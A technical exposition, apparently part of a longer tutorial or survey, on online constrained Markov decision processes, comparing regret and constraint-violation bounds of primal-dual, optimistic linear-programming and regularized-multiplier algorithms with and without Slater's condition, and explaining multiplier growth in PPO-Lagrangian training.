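When the constraint signals come from a fixed distribution, regret and cumulative violation are both of order √T times the largest multiplier. With enough slack, this gives √T/ζ², ignoring H, d and the problem size. With too little slack, the multiplier is capped at T^(1/4), which gives T^(1/4)·√T = T^(3/4). In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026) summarize the earlier rate as the smaller of these two bounds and present an algorithm whose rate does not depend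 on the slack.

The exponent 1/4 in the cap balances constraint violation against regret. As in the earlier analysis of low caps, a cap of U allows an average violation of order 1/U, which adds up to T/U over the run. But a higher cap increases the range of the scores, so the regret can reach U√T. The two are equal when U = T^(1/4).

The rates cross where 1/ζ² = T^(1/4), or

ζ = T^(−1/8).

For a run of 100 million episodes, this is 0.1:

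| Slack ζ | √T/ζ² | T^(3/4) | Smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The crossing point falls very slowly as runs get longer. Halving it takes 256 times as many episodes.

The constants make the actual threshold much higher. With bandit feedback, the √T theorem requires ζ to be at least H√(112d)·T^(−1/8). Even if the slack equals H, its largest possible value, the theorem needs about 157 million episodes with one constraint, compared with 160,000 under full feedback. For the warehouse robot, with H = 100 and ζ = 1, the bandit bound on the multiplier is 1.12 million, although λ* is 4/3. The theorem applies only after about 1.6 × 10²⁴ episodes, so in any realistic run the robot has only the T^(3/4) guarantee.

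### What remains possible when constraints change

Stradi and colleagues call their algorithm best-of-both-worlds because it has guarantees for both fixed and arbitrarily changing constraint distributions, without being told which case it faces. The two guarantees are not equally strong. When constraints change arbitrarily, the result by Mannor and colleagues rules out sublinear regret and violation together if the comparison policy only has to satisfy the constraints on average over the run. Given enough slack, both CMDP algorithms instead keep the violation at order √T/ζ² and earn roughly a fraction

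ζ/(H + ζ)

of the optimal reward.

This fraction comes from mixing two policies. Suppose the agent follows the optimal policy with probability ζ/(H + ζ) and the safe policy otherwise. The optimal policy may fall short of the constraint by as much as H in an episode, but the safe policy has a margin of at least ζ in every episode. The expected shortfall is therefore no larger than the expected surplus, so the mixture satisfies the constraint in every episode and earns at least that fraction of the optimum. With the robot's values of H and ζ, the guarantee is only about 1% of the optimum.

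For single decisions (H = 1), Bernasconi and colleagues prove that no algorithm with sublinear violation can guarantee a larger fraction of the optimum than ζ/(1 + ζ). They compare two problems that are identical for the first T/2 rounds. In those rounds, action 1 earns 1 but falls short of the constraint by 1, while action 2 earns nothing and satisfies it with a margin of ζ. In the second half of problem A, action 1 earns nothing but has a surplus of 1, so always taking it earns T/2 and satisfies the constraint on average. In the second half of problem B, action 1 stays the same, but the margin of action 2 shrinks almost to zero, leaving hardly any way to make up for earlier shortfalls. To keep its violation sublinear in problem B, a learner can take action 1 in at most about a fraction ζ/(1 + ζ) of the first T/2 rounds. Because it must act the same way in those rounds of problem A, it earns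 only that fraction of the optimum there.

The √T/ζ² regret bound holds again if the comparison policy must satisfy the constraints in every episode, because such a policy never incurs a penalty, whatever the multiplier is. Stradi and colleagues prove this bound for bandit feedback, again with a weaker T^(3/4) bound when there is too little slack.

### Cancelled violations and very small steps

All these bounds apply to cumulative violation rather than hard violation, so safe episodes can offset unsafe ones. The CMDP algorithms are also tabular, and their step sizes shrink as the tables grow. With full feedback, S states and A actions, the proof uses

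η = 1/(100dSA√(T ln(T²/δ))),

where δ is the permitted probability of error. For the robot with ten locations, which has 1,000 states and two actions, η is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ in a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.05. Even if the robot exceeded its limit by two collisions in every episode, λ would reach only about 0.002 by the end of the run, far below the 4/3 needed to make the long route worthwhile. A designer could use larger steps, but the proof would no longer apply.

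The interval guarantee is itself a strong requirement, and it is one of the reasons Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) looked for alternatives to primal-dual methods in *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*.

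## Linear-programming methods that need no strictly feasible policy

When a CMDP has few enough states and actions to list, an algorithm can avoid using a multiplier by estimating which occupancy measures satisfy the constraint and choosing one of them in each episode. If the constraint signals come from a fixed distribution, regret and hard violation are both of order √K over K episodes, even when the slack ζ is zero. However, the algorithm has to solve a large optimization problem in every episode.

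### One episode of optimistic planning

Efroni and colleagues proposed the basic version, OptCMDP, in 2020. Each episode has four steps:

1. For every step, state and action, compute the average observed reward and constraint signal, and the frequency of each next state.
2. Put a confidence interval around each estimate. After n visits to a state-action pair, its width is of order 1/√n.
3. Replace each average signal with the upper end of its interval. Among all policies and all transition models within the intervals, find the combination with the highest reward value whose constraint value is at least b.
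4. Run the policy for one episode and add the new data.

Step 3 chooses a policy and a transition model at the same time, and multiplying the two would make the problem nonlinear. OptCMDP avoids this by using the variables z_h(s,a,s'), the probability that at step h the agent is in state s, takes action a and moves to s'. If the interval for that transition runs from l to u, the condition becomes

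l·Σ_y z_h(s,a,y) ≤ z_h(s,a,s') ≤ u·Σ_y z_h(s,a,y),

which is linear in z. With S states, A actions and H steps, the program has about S²AH variables. For a warehouse robot with ten locations, two actions and 100 steps, that is 20,000.

### Why a feasible policy is enough

With high probability, all the intervals contain the true values throughout the run. When they do, every policy that satisfies the true constraint, including π*, also satisfies the optimistic one, because the true transitions are among the candidates and using the upper ends of the intervals can only raise the policy's constraint value. The program therefore has a solution whenever the real problem does.

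Write Ṽ_r and Ṽ_c for the values that the program assigns to its chosen policy π_k. Then Ṽ_c(π_k) ≥ b, and Ṽ_r(π_k) ≥ V_r(π*) because the program could have chosen π*. Hence

V_r(π*) − V_r(π_k) ≤ Ṽ_r(π_k) − V_r(π_k),

b − V_c(π_k) ≤ Ṽ_c(π_k) − V_c(π_k).

Both right-hand sides are estimation errors for the policy the agent runs, so running it reduces them. The nth visit to a pair adds an error of order 1/√n, and these errors sum to order √K. Because the inequalities hold in each episode separately, the violation bound does not rely on safe episodes offsetting unsafe ones.

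In a capped primal-dual method, ζ enters when the proof converts a joint bound on reward loss and violation into a bound on violation alone. Here the proof bounds reward loss and violation separately from the start. The linear program still has an optimal multiplier, which can be very large when the slack is small, but no step size, cap or error bound depends on it.

The slack would also matter if the agent used the lower ends of the intervals to make sure it stayed safe. Suppose the two-route robot's estimates are correct, but it allows for an error of 0.3 collisions on each route. The table shows how often it would take the short route.

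| Collision limit | Slack ζ | Optimistic probability of short route | Resulting collisions | Pessimistic probability of short route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.4 | No policy passes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.3 | No policy passes |

The optimistic policy exceeds the limit by 0.3 regardless of the slack, and the pessimistic approach stops working once the slack is below 0.3. This is why the regret bound depends on the slack again in Zuo and Stradi's setting, where every episode must be safe.

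Optimism can lead to large constraint violations early on. In a run of a million episodes with a 5% error probability, OptCMDP's interval for a constraint signal extends 7.3/√n to either side of the average after n visits to a state-action pair. Over 100 steps, these margins still add up to two collisions after about 135,000 visits to each pair. Until then, the short route, which causes four collisions, appears to meet a limit of two. Even if the robot knew the transitions, its hard violation could reach about 270,000 before it ruled out taking that route every time.

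Efroni and colleagues also give a smaller program with SAH variables, or 2,000 for the robot. It uses a single transition model and adds a bonus to the signals to account for the model's errors. The bonus can push the estimated values far outside the range from 0 to H. The part of the regret bound that does not grow with K then rises from about 20 million to 20 trillion for the robot, ignoring constants and logarithms. Standard algorithms truncate such values at each step, but Efroni and colleagues found no clear way to do this with occupancy measures.

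### SV-OPS: small steps within the optimistic set

OptCMDP needs rewards from a fixed distribution, since otherwise past averages are poor predictors of rewards in the next episode. Stradi and colleagues keep the optimistic set but allow losses to change arbitrarily between episodes. In their 2025 paper on hard constraints, they point out that two simple approaches fail. Ignoring the constraint can make violation proportional to the number of episodes T, and exploring at random to find the safe policies can make regret proportional to T.

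Their algorithm, SV-OPS, instead changes its occupancy measure gradually. The agent sees only the losses and constraint signals along its path. After each episode, the algorithm does the following:

1. Update the averages and confidence intervals.
2. Estimate the loss of each visited pair by dividing the observed loss by an upper estimate of the visiting probability plus a small constant, which keeps the result from becoming too large.
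3. Multiply each entry of the occupancy measure by exp(−η × estimated loss), where η is the step size.
4. Find the closest occupancy measure, in relative entropy, that is consistent with a plausible transition model and satisfies the optimistic constraint.

The last step is a convex program with linear constraints. It projects onto a set that changes in every episode, but with high probability the set contains π* in all episodes, so the usual regret proof still works with π* as the comparison policy. The violation bound follows from the shrinking confidence intervals, as in OptCMDP.

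Regret and hard violation are both of order H|X|√(|A|T), up to logarithmic factors. Here |X| again counts states separately for each step, and |A| is the number of actions.

### WC-OPS: estimates that react to violation

Plain averages also adapt too slowly when the constraint signals change. Suppose a route exactly meets the collision limit for 10,000 episodes and then exceeds it by one collision in every episode. After 1,000 bad episodes, its average excess is only 0.09. Staying parked keeps the robot two collisions below the limit, so if the averages were accurate, parking in about 4% of episodes would be enough to compensate. With that much parking, the robot actually still exceeds the limit by almost 0.9 collisions per episode on average.

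WC-OPS, the algorithm that Stradi and colleagues introduced in their 2026 paper on going beyond Slater's condition, gives recent observations more weight when violation builds up. After the nth visit to a pair, it computes

new estimate = (1 − β) × old estimate + β × latest observation, with β = (1 + Γ)/n.

Γ is zero while the total observed violation stays below a threshold that grows like √t over t episodes. Above the threshold, Γ equals the excess, up to a maximum. If n = 11,000 and Γ = 1,000, the latest observation has a weight of 9% instead of 0.009%. For pairs with very few visits, the formula can give β above 1, but the proof treats the estimates as weighted averages, which requires β ≤ 1.

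If the constraint signals come from a fixed distribution, Γ stays at zero with high probability. As long as the estimates are plain averages, the optimistic argument shows that the violation stays below the threshold, so the next estimates are plain averages too. WC-OPS therefore achieves regret and hard violation of order √T without Slater's condition, even if the rewards change arbitrarily. The earlier primal-dual methods for both kinds of constraints guaranteed only the smaller of √T/ζ² and T^(3/4), and did not bound hard violation.

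For fixed constraint distributions, SV-OPS already had the √T rate, and its regret bound is smaller than that of WC-OPS by a factor of |X|. The constants in the WC-OPS theorems are also large. For the robot with |X| = 1,000 and a confidence parameter of δ = 0.001, the hard-violation bound improves on the trivial limit of 100 per episode only after about 50 billion episodes. The regret bound, which contains |X|², becomes informative only after about 5 × 10¹⁶ episodes.

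### Synthetic experiments

These bounds describe the worst case. Stradi and colleagues also tested WC-OPS in simulated CMDPs, running each experiment about ten times with δ = 0.01 and plotting averages with 95% confidence intervals. At this δ, the theorem's bounds on regret and cumulative violation hold with probability at least 70%. Signals from a fixed distribution took one of two values at random, while the changing signals came from a gradient-based procedure that reacted to the agent's policy.

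The table summarizes the comparisons they describe. OptPrimalDual-CMDP is the primal-dual algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, and Greedy uses plain averages without confidence intervals.

| Rewards | Constraints | Compared with | Regret of WC-OPS | Violation of WC-OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distribution | Fixed distribution | OptCMDP, OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Similar to OptCMDP, lower than OptPrimalDual-CMDP | Lower than both in one experiment, similar in another |
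| Changing | Fixed distribution | OptCMDP, Greedy | Lower than OptCMDP | Similar to OptCMDP |
| Changing | Changing | Greedy | Lower, against a fraction of the optimum | Similar |

The paper presents the results as curves, and its text does not give final values or the size or slack of the environments. The experiments also do not compare WC-OPS with the earlier primal-dual methods whose rates it improves. They support the claim that WC-OPS can compete with OptCMDP, but they do not show how much removing the dependence on slack helps in practice.

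### The fraction that still depends on slack

When constraints change arbitrarily, WC-OPS keeps cumulative violation at order √T without Slater's condition, though safe episodes may offset unsafe ones. Its reward guarantee still depends on a form of slack. The algorithm is only guaranteed to earn, up to a regret of order √T, a fraction

α = ρ/(1 + ρ)

of the best reward achievable without any constraint. To define ρ, divide the threshold evenly among the H steps. A policy's margin is then the smallest amount by which it beats this per-step threshold at any state-action pair it visits, in any episode, and ρ is the largest such margin. At ρ = 0.1, α is 1/11, so if the best unconstrained policy delivers ten parcels per episode, the guarantee is about 0.9. At ρ = 0 it guarantees no reward at all.

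The fraction comes from mixing two policies, as in the earlier primal-dual methods. Here the safest policy is chosen with probability 1/(1+ρ) and any other policy with probability ρ/(1+ρ). The mixture belongs to the estimated set in every episode, even if the other policy is the unconstrained optimum.

The margin has to hold at every pair because the estimates combine data from different episodes. Suppose a two-step policy has a shortfall of 0.9 at the first step and a surplus of 1 at the second in odd episodes, with the two steps swapped in even episodes. Its margin is 0.1 in every episode. But if the agent visited the first pair only in odd episodes and the second only in even ones, the policy's estimated shortfall would be 1.8.

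This requirement can make ρ much smaller than ζ/H. The robot's limit of two collisions allows 0.02 per step. If the long route's one collision always happens at the same doorway, the route exceeds its allowance there by 0.98, even though its total is one collision below the limit. If the robot may also stay parked, ρ is 0.02 and α is 1/51. If the margin is the same at every step, α equals ζ/(H+ζ), the fraction that the earlier primal-dual methods guarantee. However, WC-OPS applies it to the unconstrained optimum, which is at least as high as the constrained one.

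Here too, comparing against a different policy avoids the fraction. In *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) measure regret against the best policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode. In *Optimal Regret and Hard Violation for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Roy and Das (2026) prove bounds of order √T on regret and hard violation for tabular problems with changing losses and constraints, without assuming Slater's condition. The every-episode benchmark can be weak, however, because violating the constraint in a single episode excludes an otherwise excellent policy.

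In *Taming Adversarial Constraints in CMDPs*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues give guarantees that weaken gradually as the environment moves from fixed distributions towards arbitrary change.

### The cost of working with occupancy measures

With 1,000 locations instead of ten, the robot's OptCMDP program would have 200 million variables, and the agent would have to solve a new version in every episode. SV-OPS and WC-OPS also optimize over every combination of state, action and next state. Roy and Das's method needs only one Euclidean projection per episode, but according to Yu and colleagues, the computation still depends on the number of states.

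The approach has no direct counterpart for neural networks. A robot that navigates by camera may never see the same image twice, so intervals based on counts of visits to each state would never shrink. It also can't list an occupancy measure for every image or check that the probabilities of entering and leaving each state agree. A policy network can be updated from sampled episodes without such a list, but adjusting its weights does not enforce the constraint the way a projection does. Yu and colleagues' own algorithm for linear CMDPs avoids dependence on the number of states, but does so by returning to a primal-dual method with a regularized multiplier.

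## Regularized dual updates that need no strictly feasible policy

A primal-dual method can also do without Slater's condition by changing the multiplier update. In the drift argument, the surpluses of a strictly feasible policy pull a large multiplier back down. When no policy has a surplus, the algorithm can create this downward pull by subtracting a small amount R_t from the multiplier's update in round t. The update adds the shortfall b − V_c(π_t), so subtracting R_t is equivalent to lowering the threshold to b − R_t. As Hong and Tewari noted, a lower threshold creates slack but permits violation. Here the total lowering over T rounds is only of order √(T log T).

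### A multiplier that grows exponentially with past violation

Yu and colleagues developed this method in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*. It addresses the same problem as the virtual-queue method, in which a learner picks a point from a convex set in each round under random constraints. Write s_t for the learner's shortfall in round t, which is negative when there is a surplus. The algorithm keeps a running total Q_t, starting at zero, and computes the multiplier from it:

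λ_t = κe^(κQ_t).

This is the slope at Q_t of the Lyapunov function Φ(Q) = e^(κQ) − 1. The constant κ is of order 1/√T, although the published version lets it shrink like 1/√t so that the learner doesn't need to know T. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick a point, observe the loss and the constraint function, and compute λ_t.
2. Move the point a short way downhill on the loss plus λ_t times the shortfall. The steps become shorter as the squared gradients add up.
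3. Set Q_{t+1} = Q_t + s_t − R_t.

The regularizer R_t depends on the multipliers so far:

R_t = C(√S_t − √S_{t−1})/λ_t, where S_t = λ_1² + … + λ_t².

The constant C is four times the diameter of the set times the largest possible gradient. The full formula adds a small multiple of κ to cover an error from the curvature of Φ. Q_t can become negative, but λ_t is always positive, so the combined loss stays convex.

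### The term that the regularizer cancels

A large multiplier makes the combined loss steeper, and the learner's regret on that loss grows accordingly. Let s_t* be the shortfall in round t of x*, the best fixed point that satisfies the expected constraint, and let c = C/2. Leaving out small terms, the standard analysis of gradient descent gives

Regret(T) + Σλ_t s_t ≤ Σλ_t s_t* + c√T + c√S_T.

The Lyapunov function changes in each round by at most

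Φ(Q_{t+1}) − Φ(Q_t) ≤ λ_t(s_t − R_t/2),

apart from errors that add up to order log T. Summing this over the rounds and adding it to the first inequality removes the terms λ_t s_t:

Regret(T) + Φ(Q_{T+1}) ≤ c√T + c√S_T − ½Σλ_t R_t + Σλ_t s_t*.

The term c√S_T could be large, because the multipliers are not yet bounded, but it cancels. Each product λ_t R_t equals C times the increase in √S_t, so the products add up to C√S_T, and half of that is exactly c√S_T. The last sum is at most zero in expectation, because λ_t depends only on earlier rounds and x* satisfies the expected constraint. This leaves c√T on the right. Since Φ is never below −1, the expected regret is of order √T.

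The proof needs no strictly feasible policy, because it compares the learner only with x*, which may have no margin at all.

A high-probability guarantee must account for the sum Σλ_t s_t*, which can exceed zero by chance. The excess is also of order √S_T, up to logarithmic factors, so Yu and colleagues enlarge R_t to cancel it too.

Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze published an earlier exponential method in 2024 that needs no regularizer. It adds only positive shortfalls to Q_t, so the multiplier never falls. √S_T is therefore at most √T times the last multiplier, and a suitable κ makes this small enough for Φ to absorb. But the last sum in the inequality then contains only the positive shortfalls of x*, so it is zero only if x* satisfies the constraint in every round. For example, if x* has a shortfall of 1 or a surplus of 1 with equal probability, it satisfies the constraint on average, but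 its positive shortfalls average 1/2 per round.

### Why a larger regularizer would spoil the violation bound

Adding up the updates of Q_t gives the cumulative violation:

Σs_t = Q_{T+1} + ΣR_t.

Because losses are bounded, regret is at least −cT for some constant c > 0, so Φ(Q_{T+1}) is at most of order T. Since Q = log(Φ(Q) + 1)/κ, Q_{T+1} is at most of order √T log T. This bound relies on the exponential Lyapunov function. With a quadratic one and a multiplier step size of 1/√T, the same reasoning would only give a bound of order T^(3/4).

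The regularizer adds the second term. A constant regularizer would have to be of order 1 to cancel c√S_T in every case, and the violation could then grow in proportion to T. The adaptive formula avoids this by subtracting more when the current multiplier is large compared with the earlier ones, because each unit subtracted then cancels more of c√S_T.

Suppose C = 1 and the multiplier is 1 for the first 990,000 rounds and 100 for the last 10,000. Then √S_T is about 10,050, and the multipliers add up to 1.99 million. A constant regularizer would need to be about 0.005 for Σλ_t R_t to reach 10,050, and it would add about 5,050 to the violation. The adaptive regularizer reaches the same total but adds only about 1,090. A designer also could not have chosen the constant in advance, because the right value depends on multipliers the algorithm has not yet computed. Yu and colleagues prove that the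 expected sum of the adaptive regularizers is at most of order √(T log T).

### The rates, and a multiplier that can still be large

The method therefore has expected regret of order √T and expected cumulative violation of order √T log T, and neither bound depends on the slack. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards at least at some fixed rate, the regret bound falls to order log T and the violation bound stays the same.

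The hidden constants are moderate for regret but large for violation. When the diameter, the largest gradient and the largest shortfall are all 1, the paper's inequalities limit regret over a million rounds to about 2,000 and violation to about 210,000, a fifth of the largest possible total. Ignoring constants, √T log T is smaller than the older bound of √T/ζ only when ζ is below 1/log T, which is about 0.07 for a million rounds. The older bound is therefore better when there is a strictly feasible point with a large margin.

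The multiplier may be large even when the bounds don't depend on the slack. In the same example, the proof limits the expected multiplier to about 250 after a million rounds and 2,500 after 100 million. This limit grows like √T, whereas slack keeps the multiplier below a constant of order H/ζ however long the run is.

Some problems require such growth. In the two-action example with H = 10 and ζ = 0.01, λ* is 500, and any method that chooses the best action for the current multiplier takes action 2 only after the multiplier reaches that level. Until then, it falls short of the constraint by 0.01 per round. Over a million rounds the shortfall is 10,000, which is less than √T log T, about 14,000, so a bound of this order allows the learner to take action 1 throughout. Over 100 million rounds the shortfall would be a million, while √T log T is only about 184,000, so the multiplier must have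 risen by then for the bound to hold.

No guarantee of this kind can achieve zero violation. The lower bound for learning with small violation implies that an algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √T must have regret of order √T/ζ on some problems. A regret bound that doesn't depend on ζ therefore requires violation of at least order √T.

### Extension to linear CMDPs

Later in 2026, in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, Yu and colleagues carried the method over to linear CMDPs whose rewards and constraint signals may change arbitrarily between episodes. The comparison policy must satisfy the constraint in every episode, but it needs no margin. Regret and cumulative violation over K episodes are both of order

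√(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K),

leaving out logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K, where d is the number of features. The earlier method for linear CMDPs with changing losses had a rate of K^(3/4), because it mixed the policy with a uniform one and this enlarged the covering number.

The new drift bound contains no relative entropy, so the multiplier's stability no longer depends on mixing. But the policy's own regret bound raises a similar difficulty. With exponential updates and changing step sizes, the standard bound depends on the largest relative entropy between any two policies, which is infinite. The algorithm therefore uses follow-the-regularized-leader, a rule that recomputes each policy from all the estimates since the last reset:

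π_{k+1}(a|s) is proportional to exp(Σ_τ(Q_r^τ(s,a) + λ_τ Q_c^τ(s,a))/α_k).

Here Q_r^τ and Q_c^τ are the estimated totals after taking action a in state s in episode τ. The scale α_k is of order H√(Σ_τ(1 + λ_τ)²). This rule divides all the estimates by the current α_k, whereas an ordinary exponential update fixes the weight of each estimate when it arrives. The regret bound then depends on the distance from the uniform policy, which is at most log|A| for |A| actions. Dividing by α_k also keeps the exponent to at most order √K however large the multipliers are, which helps keep the set of possible policies simple.

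The exponential multiplier causes a second problem. Until the proof bounds the violation, the only limit on λ_k grows exponentially with a power of K. The covering number depends on that limit, so the error bounds would be too loose. The algorithm therefore clips the multiplier at K^8. This is 10^48 for a run of a million episodes, so the clip is very different from a cap based on slack.

The cancellation requires λ_k to equal the slope of Φ exactly, so the proof could fail if clipping changed λ_k. Yu and colleagues show that, with high probability, clipping never changes λ_k once K is at least of order dH, up to logarithmic factors. The main inequality limits Φ to a low power of K, so the slope κ(Φ + 1) stays far below K^8.

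A modified version has the same bounds for hard violation. It adds only positive estimated shortfalls to the running total, and its policy update sets the multiplier to zero for episodes with an estimated surplus. However, a bound on hard violation limits only the total across episodes and does not imply safety in each episode during learning, as Zhou and colleagues note about their own bounds.

The method also needs full feedback on rewards and constraint signals. According to the paper, a few changes to the algorithm make bandit feedback enough for the constraint if its signals come from a fixed distribution.

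The theoretical constants make the multiplier change extremely slowly. For the warehouse robot with 100 steps, two actions, ten features and a million episodes, the multiplier starts at κ, which is about 3 × 10⁻⁹. If the robot took the short route in every episode, the multiplier would rise by less than 1% over the whole run, even with no regularizer, and would stay far below λ* = 4/3.

### Other algorithms for linear CMDPs without slack

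Two earlier algorithms for fixed rewards and constraints are also Slater-free, meaning they take no slack as input and their guarantees hold without a strictly feasible policy. The algorithm in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2024) searches for a new multiplier in every episode, much like the hard-violation algorithm of Zhou and colleagues. It raises the multiplier from zero in small steps until the optimistic estimate of V_c reaches b or the multiplier reaches √K.

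An upper limit of √K on the multiplier replaces the slack. If the search ends at this limit, the estimated shortfall is at most H/√K, up to small errors, so the estimated shortfalls add up to at most H√K over K episodes. Regret and hard violation are both of order √(d³H⁴K).

The search is too slow to run. If the multiplier overshoots, the policy gives up more reward than necessary, so the proof requires V_c to be within about 1/K of the threshold. The search's step size must then shrink like K^(−1.5H). With K = 100 episodes of H = 10 steps, this factor alone is 10⁻³⁰, so a single episode could require about 10³¹ trial multipliers.

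Xiyue Peng and colleagues removed this computational obstacle in 2026, but Yu and colleagues report that the method's rate is √K only under Slater's condition and slows to K^(3/4) without it.

| Algorithm | Rewards and constraints | Slater's condition | Regret and hard violation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh and colleagues | Fixed | Not needed | √K | Exponential in H |
| Peng and colleagues | Fixed | Needed | √K | Efficient |
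| Peng and colleagues | Fixed | Not needed | K^(3/4) | Efficient |
| Yu and colleagues | Changing | Not needed | √K | Efficient |

The running time of Yu and colleagues' method doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows with K².

None of these results covers neural networks. The convex method needs a loss and a shortfall that are convex in whatever the learner adjusts, and they are not convex in a network's weights. The linear methods need features that are known in advance and exactly right. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* has the agent learn its features, but still assumes Slater's condition.

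### Regularization that makes the last policy settle

Several other papers also add a regularizer to the multiplier update, but for a different purpose. They want the policy to stop switching, so that the last one is good enough to deploy by itself. Müller and colleagues replace the Lagrangian with

L(π, λ) + τ(entropy of π + λ²/2),

where entropy measures how random the policy's choices are and τ is a small positive number. The entropy term favors mixed policies, and the quadratic term shrinks the multiplier by a factor of 1 − ητ at each update:

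λ ← (1 − ητ)λ − η(V_c(π) − b).

For the two-route robot, this regularized problem has a single solution. At τ = 0.1, the robot takes the short route with probability 0.378 and the multiplier is 1.35. This single policy mixes the routes, but it causes 2.135 collisions instead of 2. The excess of 0.135 is exactly τλ, because the multiplier stops changing when the excess balances the shrinkage. At τ = 0.01, the excess falls to 0.013.

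The bound on this excess depends on the slack ζ. If λ is at most of order H/ζ, the excess is at most of order τH/ζ. Even without slack, the quadratic term keeps the regularized multiplier to at most about √(2H/τ), but this limit grows as τ shrinks. For H = 100 and τ = 0.0001, the limit allows an excess of 0.14, while the bound with a slack of 1 allows 0.01.

Müller and colleagues assume Slater's condition and cap the multiplier at HK^(1/14)/ζ. Both this cap and the step size depend on ζ, although they say that their algorithm requires no prior knowledge of the CMDP. Their bound on hard violation is of order K^0.93, which is about 380,000 for a million episodes, ignoring constants. In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps, the regularized algorithm's oscillations died down, while the unregularized one kept violating the constraint. These runs used hand-tuned parameters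 because the theoretical values would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

Two papers from autumn 2026 improve the rates but still assume Slater's condition. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes it to bound the multiplier. Müller and colleagues' proof requires the multiplier's interval to grow like 1/ε for a target error of ε, which forces τ down to order ε². Tran and colleagues fix the interval's upper end at 2H·log(e|A|)/ζ and show that the regularized optimum lies strictly inside the interval. The constraint violation at that optimum is then at most τλ, so τ can be of order ε. For tabular problems, this reduces the number of episodes from order 1/ε¹⁴ to 1/ε⁶.

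For linear CMDPs, the bound on the number of episodes for their more data-efficient version grows like 1/ζ⁶ as the slack ζ shrinks, when the policy class can represent every update exactly. Making the slack ten times smaller therefore multiplies the bound by a million.

Lu and colleagues study discounted problems with exact values, so their agent doesn't have to explore. They also use Slater's condition to set the interval for the multiplier. With one policy update per multiplier update, their method needs on the order of 1/ε⁵ policy updates, or 1/ε^3.5 if it first solves the initial problem accurately. With three policy updates per multiplier update, this falls to 1/ε^2.375. They extend the 1/ε^3.5 result to policies built on sufficiently expressive features. Tran and colleagues leave to future work neural actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and another to estimate values.

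## Why multipliers grow so large in deep Lagrangian training

Code for training neural networks mostly lacks the exact policy updates, mixing steps and regularizers that keep multipliers bounded in the theorems. Without them, the multiplier can climb far above λ* even when a safe policy exists, and may take most of a training run to come back down.

### What PPO-Lagrangian computes

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm that changes a policy network only slightly after each batch of experience. PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to it. In OmniSafe, an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, each round of training, or epoch, has four steps:

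1. Run the current policy and average the total cost of recent episodes.
2. Raise λ if this average is above the limit d and lower it if the average is below, but never below zero.
3. Combine the advantages for reward and cost into (A_r − λA_C)/(1 + λ).
4. Take a limited number of gradient steps on the policy network.

The constraint has the cost form J_C ≤ d, so the slack ζ is d minus the lowest expected cost that any policy achieves.

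Deep Lagrangian training matches the theorems only loosely. PPO is designed to stop well short of the best policy for each new λ. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) uses epochs of 20,000 steps and a target of only 0.02 for the relative entropy between successive policies. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) points out that λ can drift away from λ* even if it starts there, because each update only partly optimizes the policy.

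The cost estimate is also noisy. If an epoch contains 20 episodes of 1,000 steps each, and the episode costs have a standard deviation of 40, their average has a standard deviation of about 9. The multiplier also responds to the cost of the whole episode, whereas with a discount factor of 0.99 the cost advantages mostly reflect the next hundred steps or so. Finally, the user supplies a cost limit, a starting multiplier and a learning rate, but no slack, and the code sets no upper limit on λ unless the user adds one.

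### How fast the multiplier climbs

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a similar library, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, an initial multiplier of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and an episode cost of 50. A plain gradient step would add

0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.875

to the multiplier. At that rate λ passes 50 after 58 updates.

As long as λ stays above zero, plain gradient steps make it a running total of past violations, multiplied by the learning rate. Suppose the cost falls steadily from 50 to the limit of 25 over 100 epochs, with a learning rate of about 0.035. The violations add up to 1,250, and λ reaches about 44. If the same fall takes 200 epochs, λ reaches about 88. The peak reflects how long the network took to become safe and does not depend on λ*, which might be 1. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang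 and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes sharp cost spikes early in training and swings in λ even when the policy can eventually meet the limit.

The running total also explains why the multiplier lags behind the cost. While the cost is above the limit, λ keeps rising, even if the cost is already falling fast. It peaks only when the cost falls back to the limit, so the penalty is most severe just when the policy no longer needs a stronger one. Stooke and colleagues observed a lag of a quarter cycle between the cost and multiplier curves, which they note is typical of a badly tuned controller that reacts only to accumulated error.

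However, according to its documentation, SafePO updates the multiplier with Adam instead of the plain gradient formula. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by their typical size. If the violation is steady, its size cancels, so each update moves λ by about the learning rate, here 0.035. OmniSafe's tutorial *Lagrangian Methods* gives the plain formula, but the library's code uses whichever PyTorch optimizer is set in the configuration.

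| | Plain gradient | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Rise per update at a steady cost of 50 | 0.875 | About 0.035 |
| Rise per update at a steady cost of 30 | 0.175 | About 0.035 |
| λ after 500 updates at a cost of 50 | About 438 | About 17.5 |
| Updates needed to reach 50 at a cost of 50 | 58 | About 1,430 |

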